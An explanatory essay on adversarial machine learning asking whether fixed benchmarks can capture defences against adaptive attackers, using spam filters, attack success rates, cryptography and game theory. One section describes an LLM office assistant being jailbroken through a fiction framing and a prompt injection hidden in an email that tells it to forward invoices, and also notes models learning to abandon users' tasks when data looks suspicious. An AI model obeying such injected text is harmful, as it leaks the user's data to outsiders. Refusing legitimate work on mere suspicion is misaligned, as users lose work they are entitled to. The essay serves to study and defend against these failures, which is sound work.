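# Whether defence against adaptive attackers can be captured by a fixed objective or benchmark

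## Protective tasks, training objectives and attackers who adapt

A protective task is one that succeeds when an opponent fails and legitimate use continues. A spam filter, for example, works when it keeps spam out of the inbox and lets all other mail through. Other examples are malware detection, which separates harmful programs from harmless ones, and keeping a chatbot from helping someone commit a crime. Developers often build these defences with machine learning, which requires someone to define success in advance, usually as a number to minimise and a test to pass. Some critics argue that no definition fixed in advance can capture a protective task, because opponents will work around it.

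Many machine-learning tasks have no opponent. The introduction to the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* gives the example of a bank app that reads cheques, in which a model sorts each handwritten digit into one of ten classes, 0 to 9. People don't change how they write digits because the model has become good at reading them. But reading the same digits becomes part of a protective task if the bank wants to catch cheques on which a forger has turned a 1 into a 7, because forgers will care which alterations get through.

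Rosenberg, Shabtai and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks and Defense Methods in the Cyber Security Domain*, draw the same contrast between whole fields. Image recognition, they write, has "no real adversary" apart from a few cases such as deepfakes, whereas a ransomware developer collects no ransom unless the program gets past the anti-malware product. They add that malware is harder to alter than an image, because changing a byte may crash the program, while a picture is still valid after a pixel is recoloured. Malware authors therefore have to evade the detector while keeping the malicious function intact.

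### A small mail filter

Suppose a small office runs its own mail filter, which assigns weights to four words: "pills" +3, "free" +1, "meeting" −2 and "invoice" −2. The filter adds up the weights in each message and sends the message to the junk folder if the total exceeds 2. "Free pills" scores 4 and goes to junk. "Invoice for your free trial" scores −1 and reaches the inbox.

The weights come from counting words in old mail that someone in the office has sorted by hand. Each point represents a doubling, so +3 means that "pills" turned up eight times as often in spam as in legitimate mail. This is a simplified version of naive Bayes, the method Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004) used for the spam experiments in *Adversarial Classification*.

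Counting is enough for a filter this small. A larger model may have millions of adjustable numbers, called parameters, which developers set by search. They define a loss, a function that measures how badly the model does on a set of examples, and an algorithm repeatedly adjusts the parameters in small steps that lower the loss. Other models learn from a reward, which for most purposes is a loss with the sign flipped. *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy from the US standards agency NIST (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), describes this as learning to optimise behaviour according to a reward function by interacting with an environment and receiving feedback from it.

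A low loss on the training examples is weak evidence that a model will do well on new ones, since it may have memorised the examples. The textbook's *Introduction* compares this to a student who learns the answers to the practice exam and then does badly on the real one. Developers therefore keep some examples out of training and test the finished model on them. A benchmark is a test of this kind that many developers share. It has a set of cases and a rule for scoring them, so that people can compare systems.

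Both the training and the grading normally assume that future cases will resemble past ones. A lecture from the University of British Columbia (UBC) shows why some such assumption is unavoidable. If an adversary flips every label in the data, training performance gives no information about test performance. The usual assumption is that the cases are independent and identically distributed, meaning each comes from the same unchanging source and does not influence the others. *Environment and Distribution Shift*, another chapter of the same textbook, warns that a model with an excellent test score can fail badly in use when the source changes.

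Sources change for many reasons, and most of them involve no opponent. If the office takes on a pharmacy as a client, "pills" will start to appear in honest mail and the weight of +3 will be wrong. The mail would change this way even without a filter, whereas spammers write "p.i.l.l.s" because of the filter. Dalvi and colleagues note that learning methods built for ordinary drift let the source of the data change over time but don't let the change depend on the classifier. In the history of spam that their paper recounts, naive Bayes filters did well at first. Then spammers learned to insert harmless words and to break up suspicious ones with punctuation, and when filters caught those tricks, the spammers found new ones.

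### Errors in both directions

A filter can block a legitimate message, which is a false positive, or deliver spam, which is a missed attack (or false negative, in statistics). Suppose the office grades its filter on 1,000 held-back messages, of which 200 are spam. The filter delivers 10 of the spam messages and blocks 4 of the legitimate ones. Whether that is good depends on how much the office minds each kind of mistake, so the loss needs a weight for each. The table shows the loss when each spam message delivered adds 1 point, with two different weights for each legitimate message blocked.

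| Policy | Spam delivered | Legitimate mail blocked | Loss at 10 points per blocked message | Loss at 100 points per blocked message |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The filter | 10 | 4 | 50 | 410 |
| Block everything | 0 | 800 | 8,000 | 80,000 |
| Deliver everything | 200 | 0 | 200 | 200 |

Blocking everything stops every attack, but it is by far the worst policy in the table. The definition of a protective task includes the clause about legitimate use because, without it, blocking everything would count as a perfect defence. The last column shows that if a lost message harms the office 100 times as much as a piece of spam, the filter does worse than no filter, and the office should raise the threshold for blocking or switch the filter off.

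Dalvi and colleagues include the same penalties in their formal model as a table of utilities, negative for either mistake, and the filter's threshold follows from them. In other tasks, the opposite mistake can be the worse one. The textbook's *Introduction* describes a classifier that is 80% sure a mushroom is not a death cap, which still leaves too much risk for anyone to eat it.

### Who the attacker is

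A threat model is a set of stated assumptions about what an attacker wants, knows and can do. Vassilev and colleagues classify attacks on AI systems in much the same way, by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. A threat model for the office filter might assume that the spammer wants a sales pitch to reach an inbox and can put any words in the message, but cannot edit the filter's weights or the office's old mail. It might also assume that the spammer will not garble the pitch so badly that it stops selling anything. People who test defences must also decide whether to assume that the spammer knows the weights.

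Suppose the office adds an assistant built on a large language model (LLM), the kind of system behind chatbots. It reads incoming mail, drafts replies and can send files. The office now faces two more kinds of attack, with the attacker in a different position in each.

An employee asks the assistant to write a convincing phishing letter. The assistant refuses, so the employee asks again, presenting the letter as a scene from a novel. This is a jailbreak, in which the user is the attacker and tries to get around the restrictions on what the model will produce.

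In a prompt injection, hostile instructions sit in content that the model reads. An outsider sends the office a polite enquiry with a line at the bottom telling the assistant to forward the last ten invoices to some address. The employee has only asked for a summary of the morning's mail. LLMs cannot reliably tell a user's instructions from text that arrives with the data, so the assistant may well send the invoices. The user here is the victim. (Vassilev and colleagues call this version indirect prompt injection, since they also count attacks in which the attacker types the hostile text straight into the system.)

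A good defence depends on whether the attacker is the user or an outsider. *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a study of how to harden LLM assistants, notes that the model can refuse a jailbreak because the request itself is harmful. Refusal can also block legitimate requests, such as one from an employee who really is writing a novel. If the model refuses because of a prompt injection, the employee doesn't get the summary and the outsider has partly succeeded. The assistant has to ignore the hostile line and still use the rest of the message.

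He and colleagues accordingly set three requirements. The assistant should not carry out the injected task, it should complete the user's task even while under attack, and it should do about as well on clean data as it did before hardening. The second and third rule out the LLM equivalent of a spam filter that blocks all mail. A common training reward gives one score to a whole episode, which doesn't show which step went wrong, so a model can learn to abandon the user's task whenever something in the data looks suspicious. Attacks then fail more often, but the model also completes fewer of its users' tasks.

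### Two meanings of "adaptive"

Machine-learning and security researchers tend to mean different things by "adaptive attacker". In the machine-learning literature, the attacker usually knows how the defence works and designs the attack against it. Security researchers more often mean someone who probes the live system repeatedly and revises the attack after each response. He et al. call the first kind of attacker defence-adaptive and the second iterative-adaptive.

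A defence-adaptive spammer attacking the office filter has seen its list of weights. "Free pills" scores 4 and has to come down to 2, and the spammer can work out before sending anything that adding the word "meeting" will do it. Writing "p.i.l.l.s" will also work, because it isn't on the list and leaves a score of 1, though it may put off a customer. Either way, the first message sent gets through. Dalvi and colleagues turn this reasoning into an algorithm. Each possible change to a message has a cost to the spammer and a gain, which is the amount by which it lowers the score. The algorithm finds the lowest-cost set of changes that brings the message under the threshold, and the spammer makes them only if they cost less than a delivered message is worth.

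An iterative-adaptive spammer may start without knowing the filter's weights. The spammer opens an account protected by the same filter, sends it forty versions of the pitch and checks which ones arrive. With patience, the spammer learns that the word "meeting" helps messages get through, without needing to know why.

In *Adversarial Learning*, Lowd and Meek thought it unrealistic to assume, as earlier work had, that attackers have perfect knowledge of a classifier, so they studied how an attacker could learn enough about one to attack it. They give efficient algorithms for reverse engineering linear classifiers, which include any filter that adds up weights, and demonstrate them on real spam data. Keeping the weights of such a filter private may therefore not protect it very much.

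The same attacker can do both. He and colleagues assume an attacker who knows the assistant's architecture and its defence and can query it repeatedly. They contrast this with a static attack, in which the attacker inserts prewritten text into the data once, without using the system's responses. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) uses "adaptive" for attackers who change their strategy to counter a defence's design, but the attacks in the paper also improve through trial and feedback, so it covers both senses. The paper also distinguishes attackers who can see the model's internals, those who see only its outputs and the probabilities behind them, and those who see only the final text. Someone who emails the office assistant from outside may have less access than any of these if they never get a reply.

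Cryptographers have had a standard answer to how much a defender should assume the attacker knows since 1883, when Auguste Kerckhoffs set out rules for military ciphers. One of them, now known as Kerckhoffs's principle, is that a system should remain secure even if everything about it except the key is public knowledge. Claude Shannon later put it as "the enemy knows the system". The design of a widely used system is unlikely to stay secret because too many people handle it. Staff take bribes, armies capture equipment, and anyone with a copy of the software can take it apart. A key is small, and its owner can replace it quickly.

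Nasr and colleagues apply the principle to language models, and add that the evaluator should not artificially limit how much computation the attacker can use either. The principle doesn't transfer perfectly, because the office filter has nothing that corresponds to a key. Its weights are the whole design, and if they leak, the office can't pick new ones at random and still catch spam.

### Attack success rate

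The usual score for a defence against jailbreaks or prompt injections is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of test cases in which the attacker achieves the goal. The office filter missed 10 out of 200, so its ASR is 5%. An ASR is only meaningful for a stated attacker and a stated number of attempts, as *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) shows.

The number of tries matters because the ASR is often computed by counting a case as a success if any of several tries works. If each try succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in *K* tries is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*K*. An attack with a 1% chance of success on each try therefore has about a 60% chance of succeeding at least once in 90 tries.

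Independence is a strong assumption. The office filter gives the same message the same score every time, so an attacker gains nothing by resending it. LLMs usually pick their words partly at random, so repeating a request can itself be an attack. Nguyen and colleagues sent each of 50 harmful requests to Llama 2, an older open model, 100 times without changing the wording. The ASR was 100% when they counted any answer without a stock refusal phrase as a success, and 50% when another language model judged how specific and convincing the answers were.

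The choice of judge can also change the measured success rate enormously. In the same study, one attack translated each request into languages such as Zulu or Scots Gaelic, then translated the replies back into English. Across three models, it succeeded in 144 of 150 cases by the refusal-phrase test and in 4 of 150 by the language-model judge. The researchers examined one model's final replies and found that 31 of 50 merely translated the request back into English, with no refusal and no help. Disagreement between judges doesn't by itself show which one is wrong, as the researchers point out, but here the refusal-phrase test was fairly clearly counting failures as successes.

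Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that many published conclusions about which system is safer, or which attack is stronger, rest on comparing rates that measure different things. The office's 5% is a rate for spammers who sent their messages as they normally would and got one try each. It doesn't measure how the filter would do against someone who had read the list of weights.

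## The argument that no fixed specification is enough

An office that treated its 5% as a forecast would be badly misled once spammers had read the weights. Critics of fixed tests think the same happens in every protective task, however developers define success.

The specification of a task is whatever defines in advance what counts as doing it well. It may be a loss, a reward, a test suite or a written rule. It is fixed if nobody revises it in response to what attackers do afterwards, and published if attackers can read it or infer it by querying the defence. The case against relying on a fixed specification has four premises:

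- Knowledge: attackers learn what the defence checks.
- Freedom: attackers can change their method and keep their aim.
- Incompleteness: the specification covers only some of the methods open to attackers.
- Lag: attackers change methods faster than defenders revise.

If all four hold, a score against a fixed specification overstates how much protection the defence gives, and the gap widens with time.

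### How far the premises hold

How much attackers can learn depends on what happens to them when an attempt fails. Goodfellow (2019), in *A Research Agenda*, describes a guard at a secure building who photographs each visitor so that a face-recognition system can check who they are. An intruder might wear glasses patterned to fool the system, but must test each pair in person, and the guard may arrest them after the first failure. Someone trying to get a faked image past an automatic detector can learn more easily, by uploading many versions from anonymous accounts and seeing which ones the site flags. The knowledge premise clearly holds for the faker, but it holds for the intruder only if they can practise elsewhere, for instance by buying a copy of the same face-recognition system, a possibility Goodfellow also considers.

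Attackers are rarely free to change everything. *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* (2019) sorts the limits into four kinds: the changes an attacker can make automatically, what the altered object must still do, the processing it has to survive (such as image compression), and how normal it has to look to a person inspecting it. These limits restrict a malware author quite tightly and a jailbreaker hardly at all. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress*, explain the difference by comparing jailbreaks with attacks on image classifiers. Image researchers confine the attacker to small changes, because replacing a picture of a cat with a picture of a dog would not reveal a flaw in the classifier. A harmful answer from a chatbot is a failure whatever the prompt, so there is no obvious reason to rule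 any prompt out.

Image defences also show how much a specification can omit. Most prepare for small changes to pixel values, but attackers can also warp a picture slightly, shift its colours or add simulated weather. In *Position: Towards Resilience Against Adversarial Examples*, Dai, Xiang and colleagues (2024) cite earlier tests of many kinds of change, in which the best defence had a robustness of only 3.3% against the worst kind.

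The same paper describes the usual research setting as a game. The defender knows the set *T* of changes the attacker may make to each input, and trains a model with that in mind. The attacker can then use any method to search *T* for damaging changes. The defender wins if the model's error stays below one threshold on attacked inputs and below another on clean ones. A win gives the defender no information about changes outside *T*.

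If nobody ever revises the specification, the lag premise is true however slow attackers are. Their speed matters once defenders do revise it. Suppose the office updates its weights on the first of each month. A spammer who needs three days to get past each new version can then get through for about 27 days a month. One who needs six weeks never gets past a version before it is replaced, provided that work on the old version doesn't help with the new one.

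The claim that the gap widens with time depends on a further assumption. Dai and colleagues write *K*(*t*) for the set of attack types that attackers know at time *t*, and assume that attackers never forget one, so the set never shrinks. Adding attack types to the set can't improve the worst-case result of an unchanged defence, and it makes that result worse whenever a new attack does more damage than any earlier one. The assumption doesn't determine how often attackers find such an attack, so the worst case could deteriorate every week or stay the same for twenty years.

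### Which part is fixed

People who call a specification fixed may mean quite different things. The table gives an example of each from the office.

| What stays fixed | Example | How an attacker can still succeed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The attack examples | 200 old spam messages | Write a message unlike any of them |
| The procedure that generates attacks | A program that rewrites each message in 50 ways to get past the filter | Use a trick the program lacks, or try 5,000 ways |
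| The threat model | The spammer can choose any words but cannot touch the filter | Send the pitch as a picture, or break into the filter |
| The outcome to prevent | The assistant sends no invoice to an address outside the client list | Get the invoice out by a route the office forgot |

The argument is strongest against a fixed set of examples. Anyone can write a new message, and a developer can make the filter catch all 200 old messages without making it any better at catching others.

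A fixed procedure is harder to get round because it produces new attacks for each defence. *Adaptive Adversaries* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents built on language models, takes this approach. Along with the result, the tester reports which model plays the attacker and how much searching it may do. A defender can't pass by memorising old attacks, but might still prepare for one automated attacker and be vulnerable to others. Nasr and colleagues warn against treating their automated attacks as a target.

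A fixed threat model limits what the attacker can do but leaves the method open. If a defence holds against everything within those limits, it also holds against new methods within them. The incompleteness premise then applies to the limits themselves, which may not match what real attackers can do. Such a defence is also hard to test, because the office can run 200 messages through the filter in a second but can't run every message a spammer might write. Defenders therefore often claim protection within a threat model but test it with a list of examples, and the argument applies to such a list in its strongest form.

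The argument is weakest against a specification that forbids an outcome. If a check on outgoing mail stops every invoice addressed to someone who isn't on the client list, the outsider who hid an instruction in an enquiry gains nothing by rewording it. They need to find a fault in the check or a route it doesn't cover, such as a shared calendar. The office still has to think of the outcomes it wants to forbid and keep the client list up to date, or new clients won't get their invoices.

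### Distribution shift, Goodhart's law and leaked answers

Scores can also be misleading when nobody is trying to evade a defence. If the office takes on a pharmacy as a client, the filter will do worse than its test result suggests, because legitimate mail will now mention "pills". This is ordinary distribution shift, and the office can fix it by recounting the words in recent mail. If spammers had caused the errors, they would study the new weights and change their methods again.

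Goodfellow points out that an attacker can also break the independence between inputs, by sending ordinary ones until the model makes a mistake and then repeating the input that caused it. Ordinary shift doesn't do this; a new client changes the source of the mail, but the messages are still independent of each other. A classifier with a 2% error rate takes 50 tries on average to make its first mistake. An attacker with 10,000 tries can use the remaining 9,950 to repeat that input, which brings the error rate above 99%. In general, with error rate *r* and *m* tries, the error rate under attack is (*m* − 1/*r*)/*m*. The office filter misses 5% of spam, so a spammer would need about 20 different pitches to find one that arrives, and could then get about 98% of 1,000 messages through without inventing any new trick.

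Goodhart's law is usually stated as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) define a Goodhart effect as what happens when optimisation causes the statistical relationship between a goal and its proxy to collapse. They distinguish four kinds, of which only the adversarial kind requires an agent with different goals. Their example is a possibly untrue story about British authorities in colonial India who paid a reward for dead cobras. People bred cobras to collect the reward, and the snake population ended up larger than before.

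The argument about fixed specifications overlaps with adversarial Goodhart. The office uses a message's word score as a proxy for whether it is spam, and a spammer who adds "meeting" lowers the score without making the message any less spam. But Goodhart's law also covers cases with no attacker, such as the kind Manheim and Garrabrant call regressional. If the office tries fifty filters and keeps the one with the best test result, it has probably picked one that was partly lucky, so the result will overstate how well the filter works even if spammers never change.

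The incentives can also differ. The cobra breeders pushed the measure up because they wanted the reward. Spammers don't care how the filter scores on the office's 1,000 held-back messages, but they can make that score worthless by sending mail unlike the messages in the test set, even if nobody has ever used the score as a target.

A system scores higher on a benchmark when it has already seen leaked answers. *Measuring Security Without Fooling Ourselves* (Abdelnabi, Hicks and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with BrokenBench, a fictional 2024 benchmark that tests whether AI agents can find known flaws in open-source programs. By 2026, developers have fixed most of the flaws and detailed write-ups are public. An agent trained that year scores considerably higher because it remembers the published fixes. The benchmark's owners could correct for the leak with a secret set of new questions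 of the same type. But the office could not use a secret set of last year's spam to learn how its filter will do against spammers who have since changed their methods.

### A weak version and a strong one

The weak version of the argument is that no finite list of known attacks captures a protective task, and the strong version is that no objective could.

Nasr and colleagues support the weak version of the argument. They write that adversarial tasks are open-ended, so "real attacks will inevitably be out of distribution", and that researchers must avoid relying on fixed attack sets to measure robustness. They still think evaluation is worth doing, and their standard is that a defence should withstand the evaluator's best efforts to break it, although they accept that this can never prove it robust. Abdelnabi and colleagues call computer security "non-stationary by nature" but recommend continually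 updated benchmarks. Neither group claims that an adequate objective is impossible.

Rando and colleagues come closer to the strong version when they write that the safety properties of language models "cannot be expressed with formal loss functions". They think these properties are qualitative, depend on context and are often subjective, which has little to do with whether attackers adapt. Nicholas Carlini, who co-wrote both this paper and the one by Nasr and colleagues, makes a similar point in a talk, *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*. He asks what mathematical function equals 1 whenever a model gives instructions for building a bomb and 0 otherwise, and says he doesn't know how to write one. This problem would also remain if attackers never adapted.

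The problems of vagueness and adaptation can each occur without the other. Attackers adapt even when the goal is well defined, as it can be in prompt injection. Rando and colleagues note that the goal of an injection is often clear, such as getting an assistant to send an unauthorised email, and that evaluators can measure success directly.

A clear objective may also be very hard to meet. Carlini's field spent about a decade trying to build image classifiers that give the right label even after an attacker has slightly altered the picture. Researchers could state this goal exactly and search for attacks automatically. In the talk, Carlini says that they had written over nine thousand papers and that the best results had levelled off. A record of failure like this isn't enough to establish the strong version of the argument, because failing to meet an objective doesn't show that it was the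 wrong objective.

*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves, under a cryptographic assumption, that there can be language models whose harmful prompts no fast filter can tell from innocent ones. The attacker hides the request in a puzzle that the model has enough time to solve but the filter doesn't. The models in the proof are artificial, as the researchers acknowledge. The result also applies equally to a filter that its owner revises every day, so it can't show that the problem is keeping a specification fixed.

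Goodfellow wants models that continue to change after deployment. He thinks that for many tasks no deterministic classifier could be reasonably secure, because an attacker can keep exploiting the same mistake. But the error rate against such an attacker is an objective that can stay fixed while the model changes.

Dai and colleagues go further and build revision into the objective. They call a defence resilient if it does well against known attacks, keeps some protection when a new one appears, recovers within a short time and stays accurate on clean inputs throughout. The office might require its filter to miss no more than 5% of spam that uses old tricks and no more than 30% on the day a new trick appears, to be back at 5% within two days, and never to block more than 1% of legitimate mail. This requirement doesn't list specific attacks, so a new trick doesn't make it out of date. But the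 office can't fully test the filter in advance, because it won't know how quickly it can recover from a new trick until somebody uses one.

### A door lock and a cipher

Suppose a laboratory passes a door lock if a skilled tester with a published list of picking tools can't open it in fifteen minutes. All four premises hold here. A burglar can read the list, buy the same lock and practise at home. They can use a bump key, a specially cut key that makes the pins jump when struck, or break a window. If neither method is on the list, the rating covers neither. Locks also stay on doors for decades, so a better list doesn't protect houses whose locks are already installed.

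The rating therefore overstates protection, as the argument predicts, but it may still be a good guide to which lock to buy. A burglar has to attack one door at a time, making noise and risking arrest, whereas a spammer who finds a message that works can send it to everyone. The laboratory could also drop the list and let the tester use anything that one person can carry. The fixed part of the test would then be a threat model instead of a set of examples, and the test would cover bump keys if the tester thought of them, but it would still not cover a burglar who comes in through a window.

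A modern cipher is a much harder case for the argument. The Advanced Encryption Standard (AES), which NIST published in 2001, scrambles a message so that only someone with the secret key can read it. Attackers have had the complete design for 25 years, and nobody has published a practical way to read the messages without the key. The shortest AES key has 128 bits, which allows about 3.4 × 10^38 keys. Trying them all at a billion billion per second would take about ten trillion years.

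Attackers know how AES works and can try any method they like, yet its design hasn't changed in response to them. The premise that a fixed specification must be incomplete fails here. As Nasr and colleagues explain, formal definitions of security in cryptography cover all possible attackers who satisfy a set of computational assumptions, including attackers whose methods nobody has invented yet. A fixed, published specification therefore captures at least one protective task, so the strong version of the argument is false as a claim about all such tasks.

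The task is a narrow one, however. Someone who wants to read the office's mail can bribe an employee or look over a shoulder, and AES does nothing about either. Limits on computation can go out of date as well. The previous US standard, DES, had a 56-bit key, and in 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, built a machine that found one by trial and error in under three days. Nor has anyone proved that AES meets its definition of security. People trust it because skilled cryptanalysts have tried to break it and failed, and some earlier ciphers looked sound until somebody succeeded. (The one-time pad does have a proof, which holds even against unlimited computing power, but its users need a random key as long as the message and can never reuse it.)

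AES still does far better than most machine-learning defences. Nasr and colleagues stress the difference between cryptographic hardness and a defence that a cluster of ordinary graphics processors can break in 24 hours. Spam filtering can't simply copy cryptography, partly because a cryptographer can define failure exactly, for instance as an attacker recovering the message without the key, and nobody has defined spam that precisely. The office can only give its filter examples sorted by hand, and fixed examples are the easiest kind of specification for attackers to get round.

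## Fixed losses, minimax objectives and the effect of publishing a defence

AES protects messages even though its design is public, whereas the office filter is useless against anyone who has read its weights. Game theory, the mathematics of choices that depend on what others choose, can be used to calculate how much a defender loses when an attacker learns the defence. This loss depends a good deal on what the developer set out to minimise.

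### Two formulas

Developers usually train a filter by looking for

min over *θ* of E[ *L*(*θ*, *x*, *y*) ]

Here *θ* is everything the defender can set, which for the office filter is the four weights and the threshold. A message is *x*, and *y* is its correct label, spam or legitimate. *L* is the loss when a filter with settings *θ* handles that message, such as 1 point for delivering spam and 10 for blocking legitimate mail. E is the average over all the mail the source produces, which developers estimate from their examples. The defender picks the settings with the lowest average loss, and no term in the formula represents an attacker.

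A minimax objective adds one:

min over *θ* of E[ max over *x′* in *T*(*x*) of *L*(*θ*, *x′*, *y*) ]

*T*(*x*) is the set of messages that an attacker could send in place of *x*, including *x* itself. If we assume that honest senders don't disguise their messages, *T*(*x*) contains only *x* for legitimate mail. The max represents the attacker's choice of the version *x′* that causes the highest loss for a filter with settings *θ*. The attacker makes this choice after the defender has settled on *θ*, so the formula already describes an attacker who knows the defence.

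Suppose *T* lets a spammer add one word. "Free pills" has an ordinary loss of 0, because the filter catches it, but a worst-case loss of 1, because adding "meeting" gets it through. The office could lower the threshold, but "pills meeting" scores only 1, the same as a legitimate message whose only listed word is "free". A filter with these weights can't catch that spam without also blocking the legitimate message. Like the ordinary loss, the minimax objective weighs missed spam against blocked legitimate mail, but it counts the spam that a spammer would send after reading the weights.

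Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues (2020), in *Randomization matters. How to defend against strong adversarial attacks*, write the defence of a classifier in much the same form. Their formula is as fixed as the ordinary loss, but it allows for adaptation because it needs no rewriting when an attacker changes method within *T*. Critics can still object that *T* leaves out things real attackers do, or that nobody can solve the inner maximum, the search for the worst *x′*. Developers who train language models against generated attacks run into both problems.

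### One guard and two routes

Suppose a warehouse has two entrances, A and B, and one guard. A thief takes goods worth 3 by entering through A or goods worth 1 by entering through B, but gets nothing if the guard is at that entrance.

If the guard is always at A, a thief who knows this takes B and the warehouse loses 1. If the guard is always at B, the thief takes A and the warehouse loses 3. Suppose the owner instead chooses the guard's post at random each night, picking A three quarters of the time. A thief who tries A succeeds on a quarter of nights and makes 0.75 on average. One who tries B succeeds on three quarters of nights and also makes 0.75. The owner can therefore publish these odds without raising the average loss above 0.75.

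If the guard is at A with probability *q*, the thief earns on average 3(1 − *q*) by attacking A and *q* by attacking B. The larger of these is smallest when they are equal, at *q* = 3/4, where the thief earns 0.75. If the guard were at A on 80% of nights, the thief would attack B and earn 0.8.

The warehouse must still keep each night's draw secret. A thief who can see the guard from the road will take the other route and make 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 3 = 1.5 on average, which is worse for the warehouse than always guarding A. In Kerckhoffs's terms, the odds are part of the design and the draw is the key, which the warehouse changes every night. Publishing the design defeats a predictable rule but not this mix. Game theorists call it an equilibrium mix because, if the thief also chooses routes with the right odds (A one night in four), neither side can do better by changing only its own odds.

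Now suppose a thief finds a third way in, route C, worth 2. The table shows the average loss under each policy for each route.

| Policy | Thief takes A | Thief takes B | Thief takes C | Worst case |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Always guard A | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Always guard B | 3 | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| A 75%, B 25% | 0.75 | 0.75 | 2 | 2 |
| A 60%, C 40% | 1.2 | 1 | 1.2 | 1.2 |

The old mix never covers C, so it loses 2. The best mix for three routes puts the guard at A 60% of the time and at C 40%, which lowers the loss to 1.2. The guard no longer goes to B, because a thief makes only 1 there. No mix can bring the loss back to 0.75, because one guard now has more to cover. A third route worth 0.5 would have changed nothing, as the thief would still prefer A or B.

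An attacker's knowledge of the defence is therefore less damaging than it looks, provided the defender randomises over a complete list of attack routes using the equilibrium mix. If the list is incomplete, that mix is no longer an equilibrium once an attacker finds a sufficiently rewarding new route.

### A filter that expects to be attacked

In Dalvi and colleagues' 2004 spam game, one player chooses a filter and the other chooses how to alter each spam message. They prove that an equilibrium exists in a simple version, where each alteration either lowers the spammer's payoff by one unit or is impossible. But finding it requires knowing the probability of every possible message, which neither player would know. The number of possible filters is also enormous. With four words, each present or absent, there are 16 possible messages and 65,536 ways to sort them into spam and legitimate. With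 ten words, there are more than 10^308 ways.

The researchers therefore mostly studied one move by each side. The spammer attacks an ordinary naive Bayes filter, assuming that its owner doesn't expect an attack, and the owner then deploys the best reply. When a message arrives, the new filter adds up the probabilities of all the spam that the spammer would have turned into that message, and counts the total as evidence that it is spam. The researchers assumed that both sides know each other's costs and payoffs, and that nobody has tampered with the training mail.

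The test used 2,412 legitimate messages and 481 spam messages from a linguistics mailing list. The spammer gained 20 points for each delivered message and lost 1 for each added word, so adding up to 20 words was worthwhile. The ordinary filter missed 94 spam messages before the attack and all 481 after it. The filter designed to account for the attack missed 93 and blocked no legitimate mail. When the spammer replaced words with synonyms instead, the ordinary filter missed 408 spam messages and the attack-aware filter missed 164.

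The recovery is impressive, but the new filter was built with exact knowledge of what the spammer would do. In the warehouse, moving the guard to B after learning that the thief had switched there would work equally well, and the thief would then go back to A.

Dalvi and colleagues found a cycle like this when they let the game continue. The spammer added the words most typical of legitimate mail. The next filter learned that those words now appeared in spam, so the spammer dropped them and added others. After another round, the original words no longer signalled spam to the filter. The filter's utility alternated between two values. To keep the simulation manageable, they had the spammer treat every new filter as if it were naive Bayes. They expected that such filters would always need regular human intervention, and suggested letting people add new features in each round.

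Pinot and colleagues show that problems other than spam can also lack a stable pair of fixed strategies. They study attackers who make small changes to inputs such as images, and whose objective penalises each change at least slightly. Such an attacker changes only the examples close enough to the classifier's boundary to be moved across it. The defender's best reply is to relabel the area near the boundary, which changes which examples are worth moving. They prove that no deterministic classifier and deterministic attack are best replies to each other, and that for any deterministic classifier, some random mixture of classifiers does better in the worst case.

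*Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game* (2021) adds that when both sides can randomise, neither gains by moving second. A defender who announces the best odds can match, or come arbitrarily close to matching, one who chooses after seeing the attacker's odds. The same is true of the warehouse example.

### Choosing a detection threshold at random

A detector that has to catch fraud among ordinary users faces a harder problem than a guard, because it can also accuse the innocent. Dritsoula, Loiseau and Musacchio (2016), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Adversarial Classification*, work out the equilibrium for a game of this kind. A user is an attacker with probability *p*. An attacker who chooses attack *v* gets

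*R*(*v*) − *c*, if the defender detects the attack, and *R*(*v*) otherwise

where *R*(*v*) is the reward from the attack and *c* is the cost of being caught. The defender loses whatever the attacker gains, and also pays for false alarms, according to how often ordinary users behave in ways that the detector flags.

In most versions of this game, neither side can play a fixed strategy at equilibrium. For example, if the defender flags everything worth 50 or more to the attacker, the attacker can choose an attack worth 49. The researchers prove that the defender needs only rules that flag anything worth at least *t* to the attacker, with *t* drawn at random. For every threshold the defender uses except the lowest, the probability of choosing it equals the extra reward at that step divided by *c*.

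In the paper's numerical example, an attacker can hit a target up to 100 times, gains 1 from each hit, and loses 120 if caught. The defender then chooses each threshold in the range with probability 1/120. One more hit gains the attacker 1 but raises the chance of being caught by 1/120, an expected loss of 1. The attacker therefore gains nothing by attacking more or less within the range, even if it knows the probabilities. The attacker's best mixed strategy imitates ordinary users, but only among the most rewarding kinds of behaviour.

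Dritsoula and colleagues point out that the defender's mix also limits the average loss against attackers who don't play rationally, such as someone running a badly tuned script. The limit depends on strong assumptions, though. One is that attackers keep the reward even when caught, which fits a malicious phone app that has already made money when the store removes it. Dritsoula and colleagues acknowledge that this doesn't fit spam, because a blocked message earns nothing. Others are that the penalty for being caught is the same for every attack, that both sides know all the numbers in the model, and that each side moves once without seeing the other's choice.

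*Scalable Optimal Classifiers for Adversarial Settings under Uncertainty* (Roussillon and Loiseau, 2021) relaxes several of these assumptions. Its model lets the payoffs from detected and undetected attacks vary freely from one attack to another, so it can cover spam and bank fraud. The defender also doesn't know which of several types of attacker is present. Both sides still randomise at equilibrium, and the defender's strategy is still minimax, so it would remain the right choice even if the attacker could study it first.

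### What secrecy is worth

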